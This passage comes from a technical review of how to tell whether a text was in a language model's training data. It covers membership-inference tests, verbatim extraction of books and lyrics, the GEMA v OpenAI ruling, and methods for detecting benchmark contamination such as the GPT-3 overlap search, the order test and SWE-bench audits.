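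A second experiment made more natural edits, using a separate program to replace 5 percent of the tokens with words that fitted the context. At the threshold that flagged 10 percent of real non-members, plain loss flagged 2.3 percent of the edited Wikipedia members and the reference test flagged 8.2 percent. Both tests therefore flagged the edited members less often than texts the model had never trained on.

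Edits like these would probably raise the loss of non-members too, so the result may be partly due to less natural wording. Even so, if a website copies a newspaper article with small changes and a developer trains on the copy, a test of the newspaper's own version may fail to detect this.

### Machine-written non-members

Some researchers avoid both overlap and newer articles by having a language model write the non-members. Naseh and Mireshghallah tested this approach on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They had GPT-Neo itself and several other models continue the first 30 tokens of each human-written non-member from MIMIR. The table shows the AUC on Wikipedia texts.

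| Who wrote the non-members | Loss | Min-k% | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.687 |
| Llama 2 | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

An AUC of 0.198 means that GPT-Neo predicted a random text by Llama 3.1 better than a random text from its own training data about 80 percent of the time. A test based on plain loss therefore tends to label the machine-written texts as training data and the real training data as new. The same happened with text by GPT-3.5, which a different company developed.

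The zlib score had an AUC of 0.958 against text by Llama 2 and 0.623 against human writing. The members came from the same set in both comparisons, so training on them cannot explain the difference. The score probably responds to machine authorship too, because machine-written text compresses well. It appears to resist the problem because this response happens to raise its AUC.

Even in the human-written row, part of the 0.657 AUC probably comes from unusual non-members, because Naseh and Mireshghallah used subsets of MIMIR with reduced overlap. Duan and colleagues used all the non-members and report an AUC of only 0.513 for plain loss on the same model and source.

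### Stronger tests

The weak results are not limited to simple tests. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Hayes and colleagues ran with 128 reference models, also stayed below an AUC of 0.7 under typical training conditions. Its AUC varied irregularly with model size, from 0.699 at 85 million parameters to 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at about 1 billion. These figures are therefore a poor guide to commercial models, which are much larger.

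The results for individual texts were unstable. For many members, LiRA's chance of identifying them correctly was close to 50 percent, and changing the random order of the training data could reverse the classification. The members it found most easily tended to be longer, with more distinctive vocabulary. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an added copy is easier to detect when the text is rare.

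Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set and found that 713 were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so choosing 1,000 at random would have found about 500. In a real audit, the share of members may be much lower. If it were 10 percent and the test separated members from non-members equally well, only about 22 percent of the top-rated texts would be members.

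*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar drop. For models trained with standard precautions against overfitting, LiRA's near-perfect precision fell substantially once members were rarer and the threshold came from reference models. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank texts by risk but advises against relying on it to identify a few members with certainty.

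Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed a test for closed models that return no probabilities, using only the text a model generates. They give the model the first half of a text and have it write 50 continuations. For each continuation, they calculate how much of the real second half consists of word sequences that also appear in the continuation, and they take the highest of the 50 results as the score.

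With GPT-4 as the target, this test had an AUC of 0.84 when the members were old Wikipedia articles and the non-members were articles written after March 2024. Hallinan and colleagues then built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles, so that both groups covered the same subjects, and the AUC fell to 0.57. On Pythia, with members and non-members from the Pile, the AUC was 0.53 to 0.54.

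Hallinan and colleagues take the highest score because they consider it unlikely that a model could accurately reproduce a non-member. But this is more likely when the non-member contains common text. If a new web page quotes a well-known speech, a single accurate continuation can give the page a high score, even though the model learned the speech elsewhere.

High scores on time-shifted benchmarks continued to appear in 2026. Sun and Cai report AUCs of 0.914 to 0.983 on WikiMIA for their method, which trains a classifier on a model's token probabilities and the benchmark's own labels. The classifier can learn to separate old articles from new ones, as the bag-of-words classifier did without using a language model's outputs, so these AUCs cannot show how well the method detects training data.

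### The best-controlled benchmark so far

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison to date in *OLMo-Detect*. They searched the full training data of the open OLMo 2 models and kept only non-members that shared less than 20 percent of their 13-word runs with it. They then chose members that resembled the non-members in quality, date and word frequencies, where they had the necessary information. A bag-of-words classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, so word choice alone no longer distinguished members from non-members.

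The zlib score performed best of 15 tests that need no labelled examples, with an average AUC of 0.68. It averaged 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on mid-training data. Shi and colleagues attribute the higher figure to curated mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than other kinds of text. When they deliberately mismatched the texts that were in the training data and those that were not, the tests' AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42.

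Even this benchmark may not fully control for repeated text. The filter removed non-members that share many word sequences with the training data, but the matching did not account for how often the members' passages recur in other documents. A bag-of-words model cannot detect this difference because it ignores word order. Some of the remaining signal could therefore come from the members' more common phrasing, as in Duan and colleagues' low-overlap experiment.

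The controls also limit which sources the benchmark can cover. Shi and colleagues left out Wikipedia because they could not find non-members from the same source, and arXiv because no candidate passed the overlap filter. The benchmark therefore does not measure how well the tests work on encyclopedia articles, which are among the most heavily represented texts in training data.

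## What verbatim reproduction shows

Most membership tests look for a small shift in a text's probability, and they rarely find one on large models. Extraction, in which a model writes out a training passage word for word, is much harder to achieve. If the extracted passage is long and hard to guess, it is strong evidence that the model learned the wording but weak evidence of where. The model could have learned it from any copy, and the passages that models reproduce most readily tend to have many copies.

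### The probability of a continuation

In the usual test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Most researchers use these lengths, according to Satvaty and colleagues. In the simplest version, the model always picks its most probable next token, which gives a yes-or-no result. Chatbots usually pick partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the passage on one attempt and something else on the next.

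Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated how probable the exact continuation is. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p = \prod_{i=51}^{100} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The tester can score the passage in the usual way, without generating anything. The table shows the result when every token has the same probability.

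| Probability of each token | Perplexity | Probability of all 50 tokens | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 61% | 1.7 |
| 0.98 | 1.02 | 36% | 2.7 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.871 | 1.15 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10¹⁵ |

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if a model had at least a 0.1 percent probability of producing it. A well-known sentence from *The Great Gatsby* reached 35.2 percent with a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1, so the model would produce it about once in three attempts.

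Text must have a much lower perplexity to be extracted from a model than to be flagged by a detector of machine writing. Binoculars flagged the US Constitution, which had a perplexity of 1.95 under one of the detector's models. If every token in a 50-token passage were only that predictable, the model would reproduce the passage correctly with a probability of 1.95⁻⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### How often models complete unseen text

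A model can also continue a passage correctly because the continuation is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens by prompting the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended. When they checked only the next 10 tokens, the model was right for 7.5 percent of the older passages and about 1.8 percent of the newer ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could therefore be ordinary prediction.

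In the 50-token check, the model completed 0.74 percent of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, which turned out to have a match in the training data.

The comparison splits articles by date, as do several of the benchmarks in the previous section. Newer articles tend to share less wording with the training data, so the rate of correct guesses on older articles may be higher than 1.8 percent.

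The gap is very wide for ordinary prose. In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's release. Apart from the copyright notice, none of about 62,000 passages had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, which is a trillionth of the 0.1 percent threshold, even with prompts of up to 800 tokens.

Verbatim output is evidence of memorization only if the prompt didn't supply the text. When asked to repeat a passage, OLMo 2 did so equally often for training text and new text. A subtler method searches for an unusual prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence. It works for Wayne Gretzky's often-quoted line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But Cooper and colleagues also made it work on Llama 2 for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after that model was trained. Llama 2 may well have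 learned Gretzky's line, but success with this method doesn't show that it did.

A fair comparison needs similar text that the model has never seen, and for canonical works there may be none. The 2026 paper gives the example of Sherlock Holmes, since there will be no new Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle. A tester can compare his stories with recent mysteries by other writers, but they match only loosely, so any claim based on the comparison needs a qualification.

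### What a reproduction says about one copy

The value of a reproduction as evidence for one disputed copy depends on what the model would have done without that copy:

$$\frac{P(\text{reproduction} \mid \text{copy in the training data})}{P(\text{reproduction} \mid \text{copy not in the training data})}$$

Suppose a model reproduces 50 tokens of an unpublished letter in 36 percent of attempts, but would have done so with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶ if it had not been trained on the letter. The first probability is over 10¹⁵ times the second, so chance is not a reasonable explanation for the match.

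For a psalm with 1,000 copies, the counting model from earlier gives each token a probability of 0.990 and reproduces 50 tokens in 61.11 percent of attempts. With one copy removed, the figure is 61.08 percent. The ratio is 1.0005, so the reproduction is almost no evidence of whether any particular copy was in the training data. Since models seldom reproduce text that appeared only once in their training data, a reproduced passage is more likely to resemble the psalm than the letter.

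A model can also reproduce text from a book published after it was trained, because the book may quote older text. *Careless People*, a 2025 book about Facebook, opens with a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, and Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B continued it correctly with a probability of 2.8 percent. The older Llama 1 65B continued a Facebook post by Mark Zuckerberg, quoted later in the book, with a probability of 13.5 percent. Someone who ignored the dates could mistake either result for evidence that Meta had trained on *Careless People*.

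Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it reproduced parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*: the copyright notice, a run of page numbers, and quotations from Malcolm X, the King James Bible and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Cooper and colleagues checked every passage that Phi 4 reproduced from the copyrighted books and found each in several places online. When a model's training data is undisclosed, they infer from a reproduced passage only that the model trained on it, not which source it came from.

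### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) classifies reproduced text by the likely reason a model can reproduce it. The paper covers sequences for which the Pythia models, given a 32-token prompt, reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly.

| Kind | Rule for sorting | Typical examples | Value as evidence of a source |
|---|---|---|---|
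| Recited | At least six copies in the corpus | Software licences, liturgy, web-page code | Very low |
| Reconstructed | Repeats a short sequence or counts upwards | Chapter indexes, numbered lists in code | None, since the model may never have seen it |
| Recollected | Neither of the above | Legal and religious texts with small variations | Possibly high, if no near-copies exist |

Models often recite licence headers. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a small OLMo 2 model completed many training passages from a 25-token prompt, especially licences, including a header that begins "Copyright 2013 the original author or authors." A programmer whose file begins with such a common header can't tell from the completion whether the model was trained on that file. Bible verses raise the same problem. In tests on *The Emperor of Gladness*, a 2025 novel, the only passage extracted apart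 from boilerplate was a quotation from the Gospel of Mark.

Recited text, which has many copies in the training data, made up most of what every Pythia model reproduced. Recollected text, which is rare in that data, grew from 4.5 percent of the total in the smallest model to 11.3 percent in the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. Larger models may therefore provide more evidence about rare sources.

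Some recollected text only looks rare. Prashanth and colleagues found that recollected text often consists of legal or religious passages, and they suspect that the models memorize slight differences between versions. A Bible verse in an uncommon translation may have fewer than six exact copies while thousands of pages contain nearly the same words. The rule also misses templates more complex than counting and repetition. Before treating a passage as rare, an investigator should search for near-copies as well as exact ones.

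Perplexity is little help in identifying recited text. It distinguished reproduced from unreproduced sequences best at six copies, but the two groups had almost the same perplexities when sequences had very many copies.

### Famous and obscure books

Copyright disputes usually concern particular books, while earlier research mostly reported averages over random passages. In 2023, Chang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models recalled books better when the books' text was more common online. Cooper and colleagues (2026) list that study among those whose sequences were too short to distinguish memorization from prediction.

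The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues used longer passages and tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked 100 at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. They started a new 100-token passage every 10 characters throughout each book and measured the share of its text that fell within an extractable continuation.

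The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
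| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Both novels were in Books3, so being in it cannot explain the difference between them. The main reason is probably that *Harry Potter* has far more copies and quotations online. However, Cooper and colleagues did not count copies, and they chose many of the popular books by hand because they expected models to memorize them.

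The *Sandman Slim* results also show that failing to extract a book from a model is no evidence that the book was absent from the training data. Most of the 200 books gave similar results, even though the Llama and Pythia models had trained on them.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that Cooper and colleagues recovered almost the whole book from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". At each step, the program kept the most probable of several candidate continuations and used the model's own output as the next prompt. It needed help only with chapter headings. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the Books3 text, where 1 is a perfect match.

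The remaining differences include British spellings in the Books3 file, such as "Mummy", where the generated text has "Mommy". This suggests that the model also learned from American copies, though a general preference for American spelling could also change an occasional word.

Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the whole story of *1984*, but not the editor's foreword and appendix in the Books3 file. If that file had been the main source, the model would probably have memorized the foreword too, so the many other copies of the novel are a better explanation. Details found in only one edition can therefore help identify a source. Publishers can apply the same idea more rigorously by planting random strings, called canaries, in a text.

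Quotations can also make a model appear to have trained on a book, even when it has memorized little of the text. The seven largest models all reproduced the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that Cooper and colleagues found in many places online. A model could have learned these quotations without training on the novel.

The threshold of 0.1 percent leaves out a great deal of memorized text. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors. They set the threshold for each older book at the highest probability for any passage of the newer one, after removing the newer book's quotations from older works. These thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it could reproduce only 12.3 percent verbatim within 100,000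 attempts per passage. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to reproduce with 95 percent certainty. There can thus be good evidence that a model has learned a text even when nobody will ever see the model write it.

### Completing text that was removed

A model can reproduce a passage verbatim without an exact copy of it in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They removed passages from the training data and retrained the model, which still completed some of them verbatim.

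1. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document and found 151,598 sequences whose second half the model completed exactly from the first.
3. They deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

The new model still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences.

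Near-copies explain most of this. A search for exact matches misses a copy that differs from a 50-token sequence in a single token, even though the other 49 tokens remain. Suppose one page has an error in the fifth word of a quotation and another has an error in the twentieth. Most pages still have the right word at each position, so the model can learn a correct version that none of the pages contains. Liu and colleagues searched for near-copies of a few randomly selected sequences that the new model still completed, and found some for every sequence.

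Templates have the same effect. One deleted sequence, from a website about surnames, included a question about where "the Irish McSweeney family" came from. The site uses the same questions for other families, including the Ragsdales. A model can learn the questions from those pages and take the name from the prompt.

A stricter filter deleted any stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This removed about 31 percent of the training data, and the retrained model completed only about 1 percent of the sequences. The completed sequences shifted from meaningful text, such as famous quotations, toward simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

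A model can also learn to reproduce a text verbatim from fragments, at least under artificial conditions. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, and trained existing models further on them. In one test, they replaced about half the tokens in each version with random ones, in different positions each time. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original exactly, because only the correct token kept recurring at each position. Training on separate 25-token pieces of the text mostly failed, and the team did not manage to produce such an effect with natural data.

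Cooper and colleagues reject the conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They argue that a passage with a near-copy in the training data is, for practical purposes, a member of that data, so the models had still learned the deleted text. The disagreement is mostly about how to define membership, since Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model creatively produced a passage without similar text or a pattern to build on.

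The experiment is a severe test of whether recitation reveals a text's source, because it removed every exact copy, not just one publisher's. A publisher who gets a model to recite its text has therefore not shown that its own version was in the training data. The 40 percent figure should not be applied to novels, though, because Liu and colleagues tested only the openings of web pages, where templates and standard notices are common.

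### O'Reilly's paywalled books

Some researchers have tried to show that a company used a particular source without permission. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) asked whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher. Tim O'Reilly, the second author, is affiliated with the publisher.

Their test measures whether a model can recognize a passage, not whether it can reproduce it. They gave the model a paragraph from a book and three machine-written paraphrases, and asked it to pick the original. They repeated this for all 24 orders of the four options, averaged the results for each book, and compared books from before the model's training cutoff with books from after it.

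GPT-4o's recognition of paywalled text separated earlier from later books with an AUC of 0.82, but with only 24 books, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.96. The smaller GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff date, scored 0.56. Rosenblat and colleagues take this as evidence that changes in language over time did not produce the GPT-4o result, though they acknowledge that a smaller model may memorize less.

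*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* concludes that GPT-4o's results are consistent with training on the paywalled text of O'Reilly books. The model could easily have seen that text in other copies. Every book tested was in LibGen, a pirate library, and the paper also mentions Books3 and excerpts scattered across the web. The test cannot distinguish training on these copies from training on one taken from O'Reilly's own site.

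The publisher gives away part of each book, including all of chapters one and four, so the free and paywalled text can be compared. A complete copy from any source would contain both, and free previews could only add more copies of the free text. If a model was trained on complete copies, it should therefore recognize the free text at least as well as the paywalled text. GPT-4o's AUC was lower for the free text, at 0.64, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.93. The difference was statistically significant in a comparison within books, but not when Rosenblat and colleagues used matched passages. They treat the difference as descriptive, and it is poor evidence that OpenAI accessed the paywalled text.

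### Song lyrics in a Munich court

The source was much less of an issue in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued over lyrics by nine German songwriters. The songs included "Atemlos", a hit for Helene Fischer, and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to Heuking's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025). Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA argued OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim in answer to simple queries.

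On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court held that both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics in the chatbot's answers were reproductions under copyright law. The exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not the training itself.

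The court inferred from the outputs that the models contained the lyrics. It did not have to infer that OpenAI had trained on them, because *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that nobody disputed this at the trial. Lyrics of well-known songs appear on many websites, and the models could have learned the words from any of those copies. This gave OpenAI no defence, because GEMA's claim concerned the lyrics themselves and not one website's copy. A lyrics site that accused OpenAI of taking its pages would need evidence beyond the outputs. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an online case summary, lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

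## Checking whether test questions were in the training data

A model's score on a public exam means less if the exam was in its training data. Developers check for this contamination by searching the training data for the exam's text or by measuring how easily the model predicts that text. But exams are often built from material that is heavily represented in training data, such as Wikipedia articles and popular code, and both checks can flag an exam because the model was trained on its source material, even if the exam itself was not in the data.

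### Passage, question and answer

SQuAD is a reading test built on Wikipedia. Each item gives the model a paragraph and a question about it, and the model has to find the answer in the paragraph. The training data could contain three different things:

- the source passage, which is the Wikipedia paragraph
- the question without its answer
- the question together with its answer

In a reading comprehension test, a model can answer correctly from memory without reading the passage only if its training data included the question with its answer. Training on the passage alone may give the model some background knowledge, but the test supplies the passage anyway. In a quiz without passages, the model is supposed to learn the facts by training on the source.

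*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) treats memorizing inputs together with their answers as a more serious problem than memorizing inputs alone. The experiments in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) separate the two cases by training small GPT-2 models from scratch. One model is trained on a corpus with the texts of the test items added, and another on a corpus that also includes the prompts and correct answers.

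### The overlap search for GPT-3

The best-known contamination analysis is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Before training, the developers searched the training data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a test, and deleted them along with some surrounding text. They ignored runs that matched more than ten training documents, because most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, but retraining the model would have cost too much.

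The developers therefore measured the remaining overlap afterwards. They called a test item "dirty" if it shared a run of words with any training document, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. For most tests the run was 8 to 13 words long, depending on the length of the items. They compared the model's score on the clean items with its score on all items. If memorized answers had inflated the results, the clean score should be lower.

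The developers designed this procedure to flag too many items. They also searched their whole corpus, including the part of the web crawl that GPT-3 never trained on, so some items were marked dirty only because they matched those unused pages.

The search flagged almost every question in three reading tests. The table shows F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

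| Test | Items flagged | Share flagged | Score on all items | Score on clean items | Number of clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,315 of 7,353 | 99.5% | 44.3 | 54.1 | 38 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,136 of 11,873 | 93.8% | 69.8 | 68.4 | 737 |
| DROP | 8,898 of 9,536 | 93.3% | 36.5 | 29.5 | 638 |

The developers then read some of the matches and found that, in each one, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. GPT-3 had trained on Wikipedia more than three times, so a search for shared wording was certain to flag tests built from its articles.

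The score changes are harder to interpret. QuAC's clean score is almost ten points higher, the opposite of the effect expected from contamination, but 38 items are too few to rule out chance. SQuAD's score hardly changes. DROP's clean score is seven points lower, and with 638 items, chance is an unlikely explanation. The developers suggest that the clean items come from a slightly different distribution. This is plausible because a low-overlap filter tends to keep unusual texts, as it did in the membership benchmarks, and unusual passages may be harder.

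The search can also miss leaks. A question shorter than 13 words cannot produce a 13-word match by itself, so a web page with only the question and its answer could go unnoticed.

On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 answered 89.9 percent of the 526 flagged items correctly and 79.3 percent of the 1,312 clean ones. The test came out after GPT-3's developers had collected the training data, but that data included some of the web pages the test's writers had used. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop on the clean items. Since a small model can memorize much less, the developers suspected that the items copied from web pages were simply easier. They could not prove this, so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

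Actual contamination may also have little effect on scores. The developers found what looked like substantial contamination of LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, but the score on the clean passages was within 0.5 percent of the overall score.

False alarms are likely to increase as training corpora grow. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) applied the same procedure to a corpus almost five times as large as GPT-3's and warned that the procedure might wrongly flag more items because of the corpus's size.

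### Perplexity has the same weakness

A tester without access to the training data can measure perplexity instead. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) did this for GPT-3 and three LLaMA models. For reading tests, it compared the models' perplexity on the test passages with their perplexity on Wikipedia articles from their training period and on articles created in June and July 2023, after their release. The larger models predicted the test passages better than the new articles, and the paper concludes that these models had largely memorized the tests.

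However, the comparison covered only the passages, because no suitable new questions and answers were available. A reading test built on old Wikipedia articles would give this result even if its questions had never been published. The result therefore shows that the models were familiar with the source material, but not that they had memorized the tests.

### Crossing passages with answers

A search for passages can be misleading. Suppose a model takes a reading test with 1,000 questions. It would get 60 percent of them right by reading alone, but it gets any question right if the answer was in its training data.

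| | Answer not in training data | Answer in training data | Accuracy for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage not in training data | 90 questions, 54 correct | 10 questions, 10 correct | 64% |
| Passage in training data | 810 questions, 486 correct | 90 questions, 90 correct | 64% |
| Accuracy for the column | 60% | 100% | |

The leaked answers raise the overall score from 60 to 64 percent. A search for passages flags 900 questions, only 90 of which have leaked answers, and misses ten other leaks. A tester using this search would compare the two rows, which have the same accuracy, and wrongly conclude that contamination had no effect. To find the effect, the tester has to compare the columns, which requires searching for the questions together with their answers.

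GPT-3's clean and dirty scores on the reading tests come from different questions, so the manual inspection is much better evidence than the scores that the answers had not leaked.

### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that avoids most of the problem with source passages. Benchmark creators usually publish their questions in a file, in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders unless it trained on the file and learned which question follows which.

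The tester computes the log-likelihood of the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions many times and computes it again for each shuffle. If *k* of *m* shuffles are more probable than the published order, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

If the published order ranks above all 999 shuffles, *p* is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If 49 shuffles rank above it, *p* is 0.05. The p-value is the chance that the published order would rank at least this high if the model had no information about it.

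A common source passage does not trigger the test, because every shuffle contains the same passages. Training on Wikipedia makes those passages easier to predict, so it raises the probability of the published order and of the shuffles by about the same amount.

This reasoning fails if the order is not arbitrary. Suppose a file groups its questions by Wikipedia article, with the paragraphs in their original order. A model trained on Wikipedia could then assign a higher probability to the published order without having trained on the questions. Oren and colleagues found a similar problem in MMLU, which has a separate file for each subject. For 14 of the 57 files, their contamination test flagged GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or a model trained only on biomedical papers. They excluded those files and urged benchmark authors to shuffle their questions before publishing them.

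The same difficulty affects a result in *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to multilingual benchmarks. Three models had p-values below 0.001 on several of them, including XQuAD, a translated portion of SQuAD. XQuAD has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps them together, each repetition of a paragraph is easy to predict from the one before, and shuffling would remove that advantage for any model. However, the test did not flag the base version of Gemma, which should have shown the same effect.

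To measure how many copies the test needs, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten shuffled test sets. They used a more sensitive version of the test, which divides the file into 50 groups of questions, compares the published order with the average shuffle in each group, and combines the results. The test detected nothing when the training data contained one copy of a test set, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. It became reliable at about four copies, and at ten copies every p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰.

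Popular benchmarks are mirrored on many sites. Mirrors that keep the original question order make contamination easier to detect, but a positive result does not show which copy the developer used. It also does not show that the answers were in the training data, because a copy with only the questions has the same order. A negative result does not rule out other kinds of leak. If the training data contains a reshuffled copy, or forum posts that each quote a single question, the model cannot learn the published order from them.

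Oren and colleagues found little sign of contamination when they tested four general-purpose open models on eight benchmarks. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, but they consider that result borderline because they ran so many statistical tests. They also note that their method detects only verbatim copies of a benchmark, not the sources its writers drew on.

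### Famous repositories and SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django. The model receives a bug report, called an issue, and the project's code repository from before the fix. It succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers.

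The repository corresponds to the passage in a reading test, the issue to the question, and the original fix to the answer. Unlike the passage, the repository usually comes to contain the answer, because later releases generally include a fix once the project accepts it. If a model was trained on recent Django code, its training data therefore included the answers to many Django tasks, even if it never included the benchmark itself.

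Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of an issue and the repository's name, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. They also collected newer issues from the same repositories and issues from other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 named a correct file, and the average for all ten models.

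| Issues | Number | o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 64% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular repositories | 245 | 55% | 50% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized particular tasks and were biased towards SWE-bench's 12 repositories. The averages do not support the claim about repositories, because newer issues from those 12 were no easier than issues from other popular repositories. They do show that models can often guess the right file in a popular repository without looking at its code. When issues from the other popular repositories contained no file path or import statement, o3 still named the right file 47 percent of the time.

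The evidence that the models had memorized tasks is better. They did much worse on newer issues than on older ones from the same projects. The clear descriptions in SWE-bench Verified can explain only a little of this gap, because the models did almost as well on the other SWE-bench tasks. But some newer issues may concern files that did not exist, or had different names, when the models were trained.

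In another experiment, Liang and colleagues showed models the code just before each section that the original fix had changed. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6 percent of the Verified tasks. Some short sections may be easy to guess, and the researchers did not repeat this experiment on newer code. Memorized code could also have come from a later release of the project.

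### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One was that many tasks were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them, such as hidden tests that rejected correct solutions.

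The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific details of the task description for at least some tasks.

- When GPT-5.2 was given part of a Django task description, it produced the condition that the fix had added. Later versions of Django contain this line, so the model could have learned it from the project's code.
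- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix had deleted these lines, so older versions of the library contain them.
- Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and its fix from little more than the task's identifier. This is stronger evidence that it had memorized the task, but the identifier includes the number of the original code change on GitHub, where the same material is public.

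In another Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from Django's release notes. This gave it an unfair advantage, but the release notes are public, so it is not evidence that the model had memorized the test.

OpenAI had good reason to drop the benchmark in either case, because the scores no longer measured how well a model would handle unfamiliar software. The examples are weaker evidence that the benchmark file itself was in the training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

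### Disguising the repository

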